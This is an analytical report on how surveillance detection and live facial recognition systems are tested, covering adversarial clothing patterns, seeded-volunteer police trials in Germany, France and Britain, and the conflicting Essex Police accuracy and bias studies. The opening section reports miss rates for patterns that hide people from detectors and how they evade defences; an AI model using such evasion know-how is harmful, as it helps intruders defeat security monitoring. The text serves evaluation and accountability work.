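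How often a system with visible-light and thermal cameras misses people depends on how it combines their detections. On stored images, patterns from Long and colleagues hid about 54% of people from one detector in visible light and 85% in thermal pictures. If the misses are independent, a system that raises an alarm when either camera finds the person would miss 0.54 × 0.85, or about 46%. A system that needs both cameras to agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, would miss about 93%.

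Dela Cruz and colleagues propose five stages of testing:

1. stored images and a single model
2. short-range laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern
3. changes of distance and camera
4. tracking over time
5. several kinds of sensor, and patterns that the wearer can switch on

According to the review, most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. A study can reach a late stage without doing the earlier ones thoroughly. Long and colleagues filmed switchable clothing with two kinds of camera but give no physical success rate. Zhu and colleagues counted carefully but didn't test a tracker. The review calls for work more like a "system audit", yet none of its five stages requires an installed product with its usual settings and staff.

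### From research detectors to installed systems

None of these studies attacked a commercial surveillance system as installed. Huang and colleagues came closest by using a commercial surveillance camera, but they ran research detectors on its images. They acknowledge that earlier patterns have had much less effect on deployed systems than expected.

One reason is that researchers usually compute a pattern with full access to the detector they then test it on, whereas an outsider seldom knows which detector a shop or station uses. On simulated images, the thermal pattern hid 86% of people from the detector it was designed for, but only 26% to 58% from nine others. Zhu and colleagues designed a second pattern to work on several detectors, which raised the range to 70% to 81%, although the rates were lower when volunteers wore it.

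Newer detectors may also be better at finding people who wear these patterns. Huang and colleagues used a 2017 detector to generate one pattern, then tested it on later detectors. A 2023 detector found 64% of the people wearing it, and a 2025 detector found 92%. These are only two designs, so the improvement may have little to do with their age.

An installed product may also differ from a research detector in ways that no outsider can see. The supplier may have trained it on footage from similar sites or set a lower detection threshold. Some intrusion alarms may react to any movement in a forbidden area, whether or not the software recognises a person. But a supplier may have built its product on one of the public detectors in these studies. A buyer can't know whether the product is vulnerable without a test.

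In a fairly simple test, volunteers would walk through the monitored area with the site owner's permission while the system ran as usual. They would wear ordinary, random-pattern and computed-pattern clothing in random order, and the testers would count alarms per passage. About 75 independent passages in each kind of clothing would give an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80%.

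### Attackers who adapt

As with masks, even a good test covers only the attacks that the testers try. If three patterns succeed on 10%, 25% and 40% of passages, for example, the system's vulnerability to the best possible attack is at least 40%, apart from sampling error. It could be much higher, since an attacker who studies the system may find a pattern that works better. The test therefore gives a lower bound on vulnerability, which testing more patterns can raise but not lower.

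Defences are especially easy to overrate. Huang and colleagues tested software that looks for adversarial patterns in images. It flagged 378 of 525 images of one older pattern but only 1 of 525 images of their new one. A supplier who had tested the software only on the older pattern could have claimed that it detects 72% of attacks.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences in simulation, and the best cut the miss rate from 86% to 75%. They used a pattern they had already computed, so an attacker who recomputed it for a particular defence might evade detection more often. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothing defeated several defences in physical tests, so an attacker may not need a different garment for each.

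A lower bound on the best attacker's success may still be far higher than a typical attacker would achieve. Most people who want to avoid a camera have no access to the detector, can't practise in front of it, and have easier options, such as taking another route. Few are therefore likely to try adversarial clothing in public places, which is the best argument for not worrying much about it there. If a detector misses 5% of people in ordinary clothes and 75% in patterned clothes, and 1 passer-by in 10,000 wears the pattern, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 5.007%, which is negligible if a station is only counting passengers.

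The risk at a power station's fence depends on what share of intruders wear the pattern, and intruders have more reason than passers-by to try it. If one intruder in five wore it, the share of intruders missed would rise from 5% to 19%. Intruders wouldn't need to understand the mathematics, because someone else could design and make the clothing.

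## Volunteers walking past live cameras

Most tests of patterned clothing used research detectors and a few people. Airports and police forces have tested complete face recognition systems on a larger scale since at least 2002. In these trials, seeded participants walk past the cameras among ordinary travellers or shoppers.

### How a seeded trial works

The German Federal Police ran one of the most thorough early trials at Berlin's Südkreuz station, from August 2017 to July 2018. The government explained the method to members of parliament in Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (2017). It had five steps:

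1. The police recruited adults who regularly used the station.
2. They obtained a good photograph of each volunteer.
3. They put these photographs, and no others, on the watchlist.
4. They gave each volunteer a transponder, a small radio transmitter, so that a receiver could log the time of each passage through the recognition zone.
5. They compared the log with the alerts.

If the log shows volunteer 14 in the zone at 8:02 and the software raises an alert for volunteer 14 within a few seconds, the alert is correct. If it raises no alert in that time, the passage is a miss. When an alert has no matching log entry, someone has to look at the picture, because the software may have confused a stranger with volunteer 14, or volunteer 14 may have left the transponder at home.

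Volunteers who forget their transponders can bias the result. Their passages are recorded only if the software recognises them, so counting these passages adds successes but no misses. The German government couldn't say how many correct alerts involved volunteers without transponders, because the police had deleted the personal data by the time members of parliament asked.

Good ground truth is also expensive. Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018) reports that in the first six months, the transponder system cost about €68,000, nearly as much as the €74,000 for the three face recognition products. Even so, the police checked the results for only a sample of days, usually at least seven a month.

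### Employees at two American airports

Palm Beach International Airport in Florida tested a Visionics facial recognition system at a security checkpoint in March and April 2002. The test used 15 employees and a database of 250 photographs, according to Palm Beach County Department of Airports' *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary*. *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport*, by the American civil liberties group ACLU, reports that the system missed the employees on 503 of 958 attempts. Its true positive identification rate (TPIR) was therefore 47%. The ACLU obtained the figures under Florida's open-records law. The Register's *Face recognition kit fails in Fla airport* reports more than 50 false alerts a day. Airport officials considered that rate unacceptably high, according to Information Age's *Airport facial recognition trial falls flat*.

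The employees averaged 64 attempts each. If each person's attempts had a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier examples, the 958 attempts would give about as much information as 57 independent ones. The 95% interval would then run from about 35% to 60%, so the system may have been somewhat better or worse than a coin toss. Visionics blamed the airport for not using the product correctly, according to Avionews' *Palm Beach airport face scanner failed*.

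At Boston's Logan airport, employees walked through two checkpoints with face recognition cameras. The technology failed to match them in 38% of test cases, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003). According to the airport's July 2002 report, which the ACLU also obtained, one system at first relied on photographs that were "blurred and difficult to process", so the misses were probably not all due to the matching software. But police watchlists contain blurred photographs too, so the problem would also arise in real use.

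Identix, one of the suppliers, called the Logan test unfair. A spokesman argued in Security Sales & Integration's *Facial Recognition Fails Airport Test* that the technology was far better suited to comparing a traveller with a passport photograph than to searching a database. He may well have been right, but the airport wanted to search a database.

### Poor light at Mainz

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the Bundeskriminalamt, tested three face recognition systems with 200 commuters at Mainz central station from October 2006 to the end of January 2007. *Face Recognition Test Results* (Schneier, 2007) gives the recognition rate as 60% at best and 30% on average, depending on light and other factors.

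*Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, a summary from the European crime prevention network (EUCPN), reports that a TPIR above 60% was possible at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. At Mainz, that FPIR meant about 23 false alerts a day, which implies some 23,000 passers-by. Quick movements and poor light reduced recognition. The testers suggested putting something eye-catching, such as a marquee, near the cameras so that more people would look towards them. They also warned that within a minute of an alert, the person could be too far away to find again.

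The Bundeskriminalamt concluded that the technology could pick wanted people out of a crowd only in suitable conditions, especially good lighting.

### Combining three systems at Südkreuz

The Südkreuz trial used the station's existing cameras and products from three companies, AnyVision, Herta Security and Idemia. It had 312 volunteers in the first six months and 201 in the second.

In the first half, the three products had an average TPIR of 68.5%. The police also calculated results for a combined system, which raised an alert if any of the three did. It had a TPIR of 76.7% and an FPIR of 0.67%, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the police of deliberately making the results look better than they were. Members of parliament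 from the Left party objected that the favourable figures came from the combination, and that the police seemed willing to accept more false alerts to get more correct ones.

When two systems are combined, the rule that finds more volunteers also produces more false alerts. Suppose systems A and B each recognise 70 of 100 volunteers, including 60 whom both recognise. Accepting an alert from either system finds 70 + 70 − 60 = 80 volunteers, while requiring both to agree finds 60. Suppose each system also wrongly flags 100 of 100,000 other passers-by, including 5 whom both flag. Accepting either alert then gives 100 + 100 − 5 = 195 false alerts, while requiring both gives 5.

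Correct alerts overlap much more than false ones in this example, and the same seems to have happened at Südkreuz. A volunteer who looks straight at the camera is easy for every product, and one who is hidden behind someone else is hard for all of them. All three products missed the same volunteer on 23% of passages. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been only about 3% (0.315³). But different products tend to misidentify different strangers. DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) reports that the interior ministry later claimed an average TPIR of 80% and one false identification in 1,000 people. If those figures are averages for single products, the combined FPIR of 0.34% in the second half is about the sum of the three separate rates.

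The table applies the results of the second half to a single day. The test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day, and I assume 10 of them are wanted.

| Alert requires | TPIR | FPIR | Wanted people found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical product | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 26 a day |
| Any of the three | 92% | 0.34% | 9 | 88 a day |
| All three together | about 67% | 0.00018% | 7 | 1 in three weeks |

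The 92% is an estimate based on the 567 misses in the second half and 6,835 checked passages that the government reported, assuming both figures refer to the combined system. The lowest FPIR is also uncertain because it corresponds to only about four false alerts among two million people checked.

Accepting a match from any of the three products, instead of using only one, finds about one more wanted person a day and adds about 62 false alerts. Requiring a match from all three finds about one fewer wanted person than using one product, and removes nearly all the false alerts. This looks better for everyday policing, although the police would have to pay for three products and the government had no cost estimate.

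In its reply, the government defended the more sensitive combination only as a technical option for special situations, such as a hunt for a suspect after a terrorist attack. It said it couldn't give a general figure for the extra police work. It also stressed that the systems would only raise alerts and an officer would assess each one before anyone acted. But the trial didn't test that assessment, so it doesn't show how many false alerts the officers would have caught.

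A larger watchlist also produces more false alerts. The critics mentioned a list of 600 people whom the German authorities considered dangerous. That is about three times the number of volunteers in the second half, so the combined FPIR would rise from 0.34% to about 1%, which would mean about 260 false alerts a day.

The press report *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* (Chase, 2017) added to the confusion by reporting that 0.3% of matches had proved false, which would mean that 997 of every 1,000 alerts were correct. A spokeswoman for the privacy group Digitalcourage called the same figure catastrophic because she applied it to everyone who passed through the station. The final results suggest that she was right to read it as an FPIR.

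### Where the photographs came from

The interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, acknowledged in December 2017 that the volunteers' photographs were very good, but that the police often have only poor ones. For the second half of the trial, the police therefore replaced the volunteers' photographs with several pictures of each volunteer taken from the station's ordinary surveillance video.

The TPIR rose from an average of 68.5% to about 80%, though it should have fallen if the new pictures were harder to match. The members of parliament pointed out that the software was now comparing people with pictures from the same cameras that watched them, and argued that pictures from somewhere else would have made a more informative test.

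The government replied that other stations had similar modern cameras, so the pictures could equally have come from there, and that it saw no effect on the test. This misses part of the objection, because two pictures from the same camera share its height, angle and often its lighting, which can make a face easier to match. Having several pictures of each person also helps, and the volunteers who stayed for the second half may have been easier to recognise than those who left. The trial can't separate these effects, so its second half doesn't show that LFR works well with poor photographs in general. Photographing half the volunteers at another station would have been a simple check.

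The government set no required TPIR before the trial. In August 2017 it told the Bundestag that success would mean a significant benefit for police work, which was open to wide interpretation. After the trial, the police judged two of the three products suitable for practical use, and the new interior minister, Horst Seehofer, said that they could be introduced broadly. In *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), the campaign group Endstation complained that everyone involved had wanted this outcome from the start. But in January 2020 the ministry decided not to install face recognition for the time being, and to add more ordinary cameras instead.

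### Eight volunteers in Nice and ten operations in London

The city of Nice tested LFR for three days at its carnival in February 2019. The legal scholars Yeung and Li (2025) give the main account in English in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, which compares police trials in four places. Six cameras watched one entrance, where security checks partly controlled the flow of people. A supplier provided AnyVision's software for free. Only eight volunteers supplied photographs for the watchlist, including one who wore a disguise and one whose photograph was 40 years old.

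The trial, which the city called a success, had too few volunteers to measure accuracy precisely. Even if the system had recognised all eight on independent passages, the true TPIR could have been as low as 69% at 95% confidence (0.69⁸ is about 5%). Including a disguise and an old photograph was a good idea, but with one volunteer for each, the trial could hardly measure their effect.

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten operational trials between 2016 and 2019, at places such as the Notting Hill Carnival, a Remembrance Sunday parade and the shopping district of Stratford. The force looked for people it actually wanted, but it also put some of its own staff on watchlists and had them walk past the cameras.

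The figures Yeung and Li cite are for the wanted people. The system scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers stopped people after 27 alerts, confirmed 10 of the matches and made 9 arrests. If the other 17 alerts were false, the FPIR was at least 1 in 1,100. It could have been higher, because operators may have dismissed other false alerts without stopping anyone. Observers from the University of Essex separately counted correct matches for some of the trials.

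Most of the arrests came in the last few trials, after the force expanded the watchlist from about 250 people to more than 2,000. With a longer list, more of the people walking past are on it, so the extra arrests don't show that the software had improved. The National Physical Laboratory's report on the trials nevertheless concluded that LFR would help the police "stop dangerous people and make London safer". The force adopted LFR permanently in January 2020.

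| Trial | Test group | TPIR | False alerts | Official conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach, 2002 | 15 employees | 47% | Over 50 a day | Too many false alerts |
| Boston, 2002 | Airport employees | 62% | No figure | Other technologies more successful |
| Mainz, 2006–07 | 200 commuters | 30% on average, 60% at best | 0.1% of people | Works only in suitable light |
| Südkreuz, first half | 312 volunteers | 68.5% for one product, 76.7% combined | 0.67% combined | Extended with poorer photographs |
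| Südkreuz, second half | 201 volunteers | About 80% for one product | 0.34% combined | Could be a major benefit to police |
| Nice, 2019 | 8 volunteers | No figure | No figure | Success |
| London, 2016–19 | Wanted people and some police staff | Unknown for wanted people | At least 0.09% of faces | Useful, adopted in 2020 |

The rates aren't a fair record of technical progress, because the cameras, crowds, photographs and watchlists all differed. The false-alert figures are especially hard to compare, since they depend on the length of the watchlist.

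### Testing on people who didn't volunteer

Yeung and Li argue that police have tested live facial recognition on the public without proper safeguards. Medical researchers normally need participants' informed consent, but the police in London and South Wales relied on their general powers to prevent crime. In the first few London trials, people could not avoid the cameras. The police changed this only after the Information Commissioner (Britain's data protection regulator) and campaign groups insisted that people have a way to avoid them. The London force published nothing about the trials on its website until July 2018, after it had run five of them. Some officers regarded avoiding the cameras as suspicious, although they had been told in briefings at Stratford that it wasn't suspicious in itself.

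In Berlin, signs and floor markings showed passengers where the recognition zone was. But FIfF's *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017), a statement by a German association of computer scientists, pointed out that people who depended on the escalator couldn't avoid the zone. The volunteers' consent was also in doubt. DW's *Facial recognition divides German public* (2017) reported that Germany's data protection commissioner had called for a temporary halt, saying the police hadn't told volunteers enough about the transponders, which constantly broadcast signals that anyone nearby could pick up. During the minister's visit, an activist detected ten of the transponders with his phone.

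Volunteers alone can't supply the thousands of passages needed to measure the FPIR, so the cameras also have to scan bystanders. Testers can protect these people without asking each one for consent. At Südkreuz, the watchlist contained only volunteers, so a false alert had no consequences for the person wrongly flagged. In London, the police might stop that person and ask for identification. A police force can run a trial like Berlin's first, and start stopping people only after it knows how often the system is wrong. A DW opinion piece defended the Südkreuz test partly on the grounds that such experiments show the public what the technology can't do.

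In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition (LFR) had breached data protection, equality and human rights law, but it didn't ban police from using the technology.

### What the police trials measured, and the replies

The two scholars distinguish tests of whether the software recognises people, which Berlin and Nice ran, from tests of whether it helps the police, which London and South Wales ran. In their view, none of the four produced clear evidence that LFR helps police find and arrest suspects, or of how much it helps.

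They also argue that the London and Welsh trials couldn't measure the software's accuracy, because nobody knew how many wanted people had walked past undetected. That is true for the wanted people, but an operational trial can still measure accuracy on seeded participants if the force adds them to the same watchlist as the real suspects. Their criticism that officers in London guessed the ethnicity of people who triggered alerts is harder to answer, because guesses are a poor basis for deciding whether the system treats groups equally.

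Yeung and Li note that the force and its representatives also claimed LFR deterred crime and reassured the public, but gave no evidence. South Wales Police ran 69 trials between 2017 and 2020. Cardiff University researchers evaluated the early ones in a 2018 report but couldn't quantify any effect on crime prevention. Yeung and Li worry that without such evidence, trials become "show trials" that make the technology look legitimate.

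Both forces responded in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. The Metropolitan Police acknowledged that its early operational testing was limited and said it had therefore commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory. It called its use of LFR lawful and proportionate. It also reported 12 false alerts from more than 2.5 million faces so far in 2025, more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024, and a survey in which 84% of people supported using the technology to find serious offenders and certain other groups. South Wales Police replied only that the National Physical Laboratory had tested the system independently.

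Twelve false alerts in 2.5 million faces, or about 1 in 208,000, is a very low rate and strong evidence against the fear that the system constantly flags innocent people. It doesn't address the criticism about benefits, because the 1,300 arrests may include people whom officers would soon have found at home, and the same officers might have made other arrests if they hadn't been standing near the cameras. To estimate the benefit, a force could pair similar days, randomly pick one day in each pair for LFR, and deploy the same number of officers on both.

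### From volunteers to wanted people

The German government saw no reason to expect different error rates in real use. It said the police had not told the volunteers how to behave, except to act naturally if they asked.

FIfF was more sceptical. The volunteers had no reason to hide, and the police offered all of them a €25 voucher, with Apple watches for those who passed the cameras most often. FIfF thought that this would encourage people to cooperate with the cameras, perhaps without realising it, but nobody measured the effect.

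The prizes could also distort the results by giving the keenest volunteers more weight. Suppose 10 people pass 100 times each and the system recognises them 95% of the time, while 90 others pass 10 times each and it recognises them 70% of the time. Pooling all 1,900 passages gives a TPIR of 83%. Averaging over the 100 people gives 72.5%, which is the better forecast for a wanted person who passes once. The frequent passers may be easier to recognise because they have learned where to walk or because they look at the cameras.

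Volunteers also usually supply a recent photograph, whereas a wanted person's may be years old or come from a blurred video. The German government had no statistics on how many wanted people it had good pictures of. In South Wales, the watchlists included poor images from social media, which reportedly affected performance significantly.

Some wanted people also hide their faces. During de Maizière's visit to Südkreuz in August 2017, protesters rode the escalators in masks and wigs or held newspapers in front of their faces. The police didn't systematically measure how disguises affected recognition, though the government later said that hats and scarves hadn't fundamentally prevented it in individual samples.

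Small differences like these can add up. Suppose the TPIR is 80% for volunteers, but one in five wanted people hides their face, and the system recognises only 10% of those who do. Of the rest, half have good photographs and a TPIR of 80%, and half have old ones and a TPIR of 65%. The overall TPIR for wanted people is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.4 × 65% = 60%. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be smaller, since many wanted people may not notice the cameras or may not know the police are looking for them.

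Testers can reproduce some of these conditions by paying every volunteer the same amount, using photographs that are several years old and taken elsewhere, and asking some volunteers to look at their phones or try to avoid recognition. They could also report each person's first passage separately. With 300 volunteers, the first passages alone would measure a TPIR of 80% to within about 5 percentage points. British police used volunteers again for recordings in London and Cardiff in 2022 and for an experiment in Essex in 2025.

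## Two tests of one police system

Essex Police in England has used live facial recognition (LFR) from marked vans since August 2024, with software from the company Corsight. Two groups of researchers have tested the software with seeded participants at the force's usual face-match threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory measured a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89%, so the software missed about one in nine passages by people on the watchlist. Researchers from the University of Cambridge measured a TPIR of 50.7%, so it missed about half.

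### Five days of recorded video

The laboratory ran Apollo 4, a version of the software, on existing video instead of using Essex's cameras. The video came from five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Police had collected it to test a rival product from NEC. An estimated 132,000 members of the public passed the cameras, and 401 seeded participants aged 12 to 76 walked among them. Acting agencies and the police cadets supplied the participants.

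Each participant wore a barcode badge that was scanned on every walk through the recognition zone, and usually made ten walks. The scans gave the laboratory a log of 3,988 walks that didn't depend on the software, so a walk in which the software never found a face still counted as a miss. The laboratory's definition of a recognition opportunity requires the person to face the camera, but a barcode scan can't show that, so apparently every scanned walk counted as an opportunity.

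The police asked participants to walk normally, without looking down at a phone as they approached the camera or bunching into one large group. Participants didn't have to look at the camera. The laboratory explains that it wanted to measure accuracy on the faces the system processes, not how often people hide them. That is reasonable, but wanted people look at their phones too, so their TPIR would probably be lower. All five days were bright and sunny, and several participants wore sunhats and sunglasses, as many passers-by did.

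The reference photographs were about as good as they could be. Photographers took them on the same day as the walks, so the participants had the same haircut and beard in the street as on the watchlist. They followed the standard for custody photographs, with the face square to the camera, even light and a plain grey background, and retook any that fell short.

To make false alerts more likely, the laboratory used about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It compared the video with these photographs but left out the participants' own, so any alert for a participant was false. It discarded alerts for members of the public because it had no record of who they were, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is based only on the 401 participants.

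At threshold 55, the software raised seven false alerts in the 3,988 walks with the long list. With a list of 2,000 photographs, about the average in Essex, the expected number would have been less than 0.1, too few to measure. The laboratory therefore measured the FPIR with the long list and scaled it down for lists of 18,000 and 1,800. The last column here gives the FPIR scaled to a list of 2,000.

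| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts | Participants who triggered them | FPIR with 180,000 photographs | Projected FPIR with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1.20% | 1 in 7,500 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 0.52% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.17% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.05% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | none observed | none observed |

The projections look more precise than they are. The FPIR of 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be more than twice as high. With a list of 2,000, a rate that high would mean about 1 false alert in 21,000 passages instead of 1 in 51,000. Scaling also assumes that the shorter list contains the same kinds of faces and photographs as the long one, which was not always true in Essex.

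NEC's software had gone through the same test earlier. With a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, it falsely matched 1 person in 6,000, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*, which covers the laboratory's 2023 report. Corsight's result at threshold 55 scales to about 1 in 10,000 for a watchlist of that size. This doesn't show that Corsight's software is better, because its figure depends on three people and the FPIR depends on where each operator sets the threshold. For older versions of NEC's software, the same article gives an average of 1 in 1,000 across four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000.

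### Actors walking past working vans

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge describe their experiment in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, which Essex Police published on its website in March 2026. In February 2025, they had 188 paid actors of varied age, sex and ethnicity walk past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in operational use.

Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, describes the experiment in *Equality impact assessment* (2026) as a broad replication of the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software. The researchers wanted to know how often the system was right at different thresholds, whether this varied between groups of people, and whether any variation was related to partly covered faces.

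Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* cites 2,251 observations from the Cambridge report, or about 12 for each actor. Only six of them were false identifications. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) as 50.7% at threshold 55.

Chance can't explain the 39-point gap between 89.3% in the laboratory and 50.7% in Chelmsford. Because the same people walked repeatedly, the laboratory's 3,988 walks gave about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. If walks by the same person were as alike in Chelmsford, the 2,251 observations there were equivalent to about 600 independent ones, with a margin of 4 points. Even if each actor counted only once, the margin would be about 7 points.

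### Where 39 percentage points could have gone

Several differences between the tests are documented:

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| What ran | Software on stored video | Complete system in live use |
| Where | Central London and Cardiff | Chelmsford |
| When people walked | July and August 2022, in sunshine | February 2025 |
| Cameras | Two, from the 2022 deployments | Those on Essex Police's vans |
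| People and passages | 401 people, 3,988 walks | 188 people, 2,251 observations |

Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is conjecture. But the laboratory's own figures give some idea of what is plausible.

The TPIR in the laboratory's test ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day at Piccadilly Circus. In Oxford Street alone, it was 84%, 91% and 85% on three days within a ten-day period. All of these days were sunny, so a different day and crowd can shift the result by several percentage points even in good weather. February light could have a larger effect, as the results in poor light at Mainz suggest.

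At the time, the Essex system tried to recognise a face once it was 50 pixels in size. The force later raised the minimum to 60 pixels to get a better image before any alert. Corsight also changed its software to make camera settings easier to manage, for example when the force fits a new wide lens. A wider lens covers more of the street but leaves fewer pixels for each face. It isn't clear which lenses the vans had in February 2025.

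The laboratory's video showed a realistic crowd, but it was stored, so the software didn't have to skip frames to keep up, as it might with live video.

A good reference photograph could account for many points of the difference if the actors in Chelmsford had poorer ones. Jennings doesn't describe their photographs, so this is a guess.

Corsight may have updated its software between the actors' walks and the laboratory's testing, which Jennings dates to May 2025, three months later. The company also changed the software in response to the Cambridge findings, but it isn't clear whether the laboratory received the changed version.

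Different counting rules could explain part of the gap between the laboratory's true-positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89.3% and the Cambridge researchers' 50.7%. The laboratory's participants weren't supposed to look down at their phones, while the Cambridge researchers studied partly covered faces. If the Cambridge researchers counted every passage with a hidden face as a miss, that alone would lower their TPIR. But it would explain the whole gap only if about 43% of the passages were unusable (1 − 50.7 ÷ 89.3).

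The length of the watchlist is unlikely to explain the difference in TPIR, because the laboratory used a far longer list than any British force and still got the higher rate.

Several moderate problems could together cause a large drop in TPIR. For example, if poorer light, smaller faces and a few more people looking down each eliminated 17% of the correct alerts that would otherwise have occurred, a TPIR of 89.3% would fall to 89.3% × 0.83³, or about 51%.

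When Essex Police used the system in Southend on 19 October 2024, it scanned 39,401 faces and raised five alerts, one of them false. The force later reran the footage at a threshold of 40, which produced alerts for nine people, including the original five. The other four looked like people on the watchlist, but the force couldn't be sure they were the same people.

If all four were real matches, the system identified four of at least eight wanted people at threshold 55, close to the Cambridge result. But in the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the TPIR only from 89% to 95%. At those rates, the chance that a threshold of 55 would miss at least four of eight people who scored above 40 is about 1 in 1,000. Many correct matches in Southend therefore seem to have scored lower than in the laboratory's test, which suggests poorer images or photographs. However, eight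 people is a small sample, and nobody confirmed who the extra four were.

Corsight's software had done better in an earlier test, the US Department of Homeland Security's checkpoint rally of September 2022, where it correctly identified 99.8% of volunteers, according to Jennings. The force used this result when it chose the product. The rates of 99.8%, 89% and 51% aren't directly comparable, because the software changed as well as the setting, but they show that a checkpoint score is a poor guide to how well a system will work from a van in a shopping street.

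A fairly cheap experiment could narrow down the causes. Essex Police would repeat the actors' walks, save the video, and give it to the laboratory to replay. If the replay produced a TPIR of about 89%, the problem would be in the live processing. If the TPIR stayed near 51%, the problem would be in the video, the photographs or the software version, and the laboratory could rerun the same video with different photographs or a different version.

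### False alerts for Black women

The laboratory classed the software as equitable because differences between groups were not statistically significant at threshold 55. For false alerts, this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three people triggered them, far too few to compare six groups. One Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman accounted for all seven false alerts. The published rates imply that the woman triggered five of them, on half of her ten walks.

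Lower thresholds produce more false alerts, so they make differences between groups easier to see. At a threshold of 50, the FPIR was 1.7% for Black participants, 0.2% for Asian participants and zero for white participants, and the difference was statistically significant. Black women had the highest rate, 2.7%, and accounted for about 16 of the 21 false alerts. At 40, the rate was 10% for Black women and 0.2% for white women.

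These results don't show that the pattern disappears at a threshold of 55. Six of the seven remaining alerts involved Black participants, who made up 28% of all participants. Raising the threshold benefits everyone by making false alerts rarer, but it also leaves too few to show whether one group still gets more of them.

The laboratory's criteria deal with this by counting a statistically significant difference as inequitable only when the worst-affected group's FPIR is above 1 in 1,000, the College of Policing's suggested limit. With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 50, the projected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the software fails. With 1,800 photographs, it is about 1 in 3,700, so the software passes. In both cases, a Black woman's risk of a false alert is about five times the average. The rule is defensible if a very small risk is acceptable however unevenly it falls,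 but people who expect equal treatment from the police may reasonably disagree.

The false alert rate also depends on who is on the watchlist. People most often resemble others of the same sex and ethnicity, so adding more Black women to the list generally means more false alerts for Black women who walk by. The laboratory's list was one-third Black. If a list of 2,000 were 10% Black instead, and Black passers-by falsely matched only photographs of Black people, their FPIR would be less than a third of the projection. But outsiders can't make this correction because Essex Police doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, according to *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's summary of the two tests.

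In the Cambridge test, four of the six false identifications involved Black actors, who accounted for 24% of the observations. If the errors had been distributed randomly across the observations, four or more of the six would have involved Black actors only about 3% of the time. Bland and Verrey called the imbalance unlikely to be due to chance alone, but "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their caution is sensible because one actor may have triggered several of the errors, as the woman in the laboratory's test did.

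Essex Police, by contrast, states in its summary that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, and Jennings writes that there is no such disparity at threshold 55. He may be right if the six errors happened at lower thresholds. But the force's general statement leaves out the Cambridge researchers' warning and the laboratory's significant result at threshold 50.

### Who gets recognised more often

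The public dispute was mainly about correct alerts. In the Cambridge test, the system recognised men more often than women, and Black actors more often than white actors. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would recognise about 10 more of the Black people. Bland told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, which he thought "warrants further investigation".

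Because the same actors walked repeatedly, the difference is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent observations. If the observations were independent, a 10-point gap between Black actors and everyone else would be about four standard errors. If walks by the same actor have a correlation of 0.25, as assumed above, the gap is about two standard errors, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

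The laboratory recorded a true positive identification rate of 90.8% for Black participants and 87.6% for white participants, and judged the differences between ethnic groups not significant. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and white participants runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't establish that the software recognises both groups equally well, although it makes a 10-point difference unlikely under the test conditions.

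The two results are more compatible than they look. When a system recognises nearly everyone, higher scores for one group can raise that group's TPIR only slightly. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and those of Black people are slightly higher. A shift large enough to produce TPIRs of 60% and 50% would raise a TPIR of 87.6% to about 92%, a difference of just over 4 points, compared with the 3 points measured in the laboratory. The software could therefore have the same underlying bias in both places, with poor conditions in Chelmsford making it more visible.

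The largest gap in the laboratory's test was between Black men, at 94.3%, and white men, at 86.5%. The laboratory found no significant difference when it compared all six groups of women and men together (p = 0.15), but the gap between these two groups is about three times its standard error. Picking out the highest and lowest of six groups exaggerates the gap, and more Black participants walked on the day with the best results. However, the Cambridge researchers found a difference in the same direction with different people in another town, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

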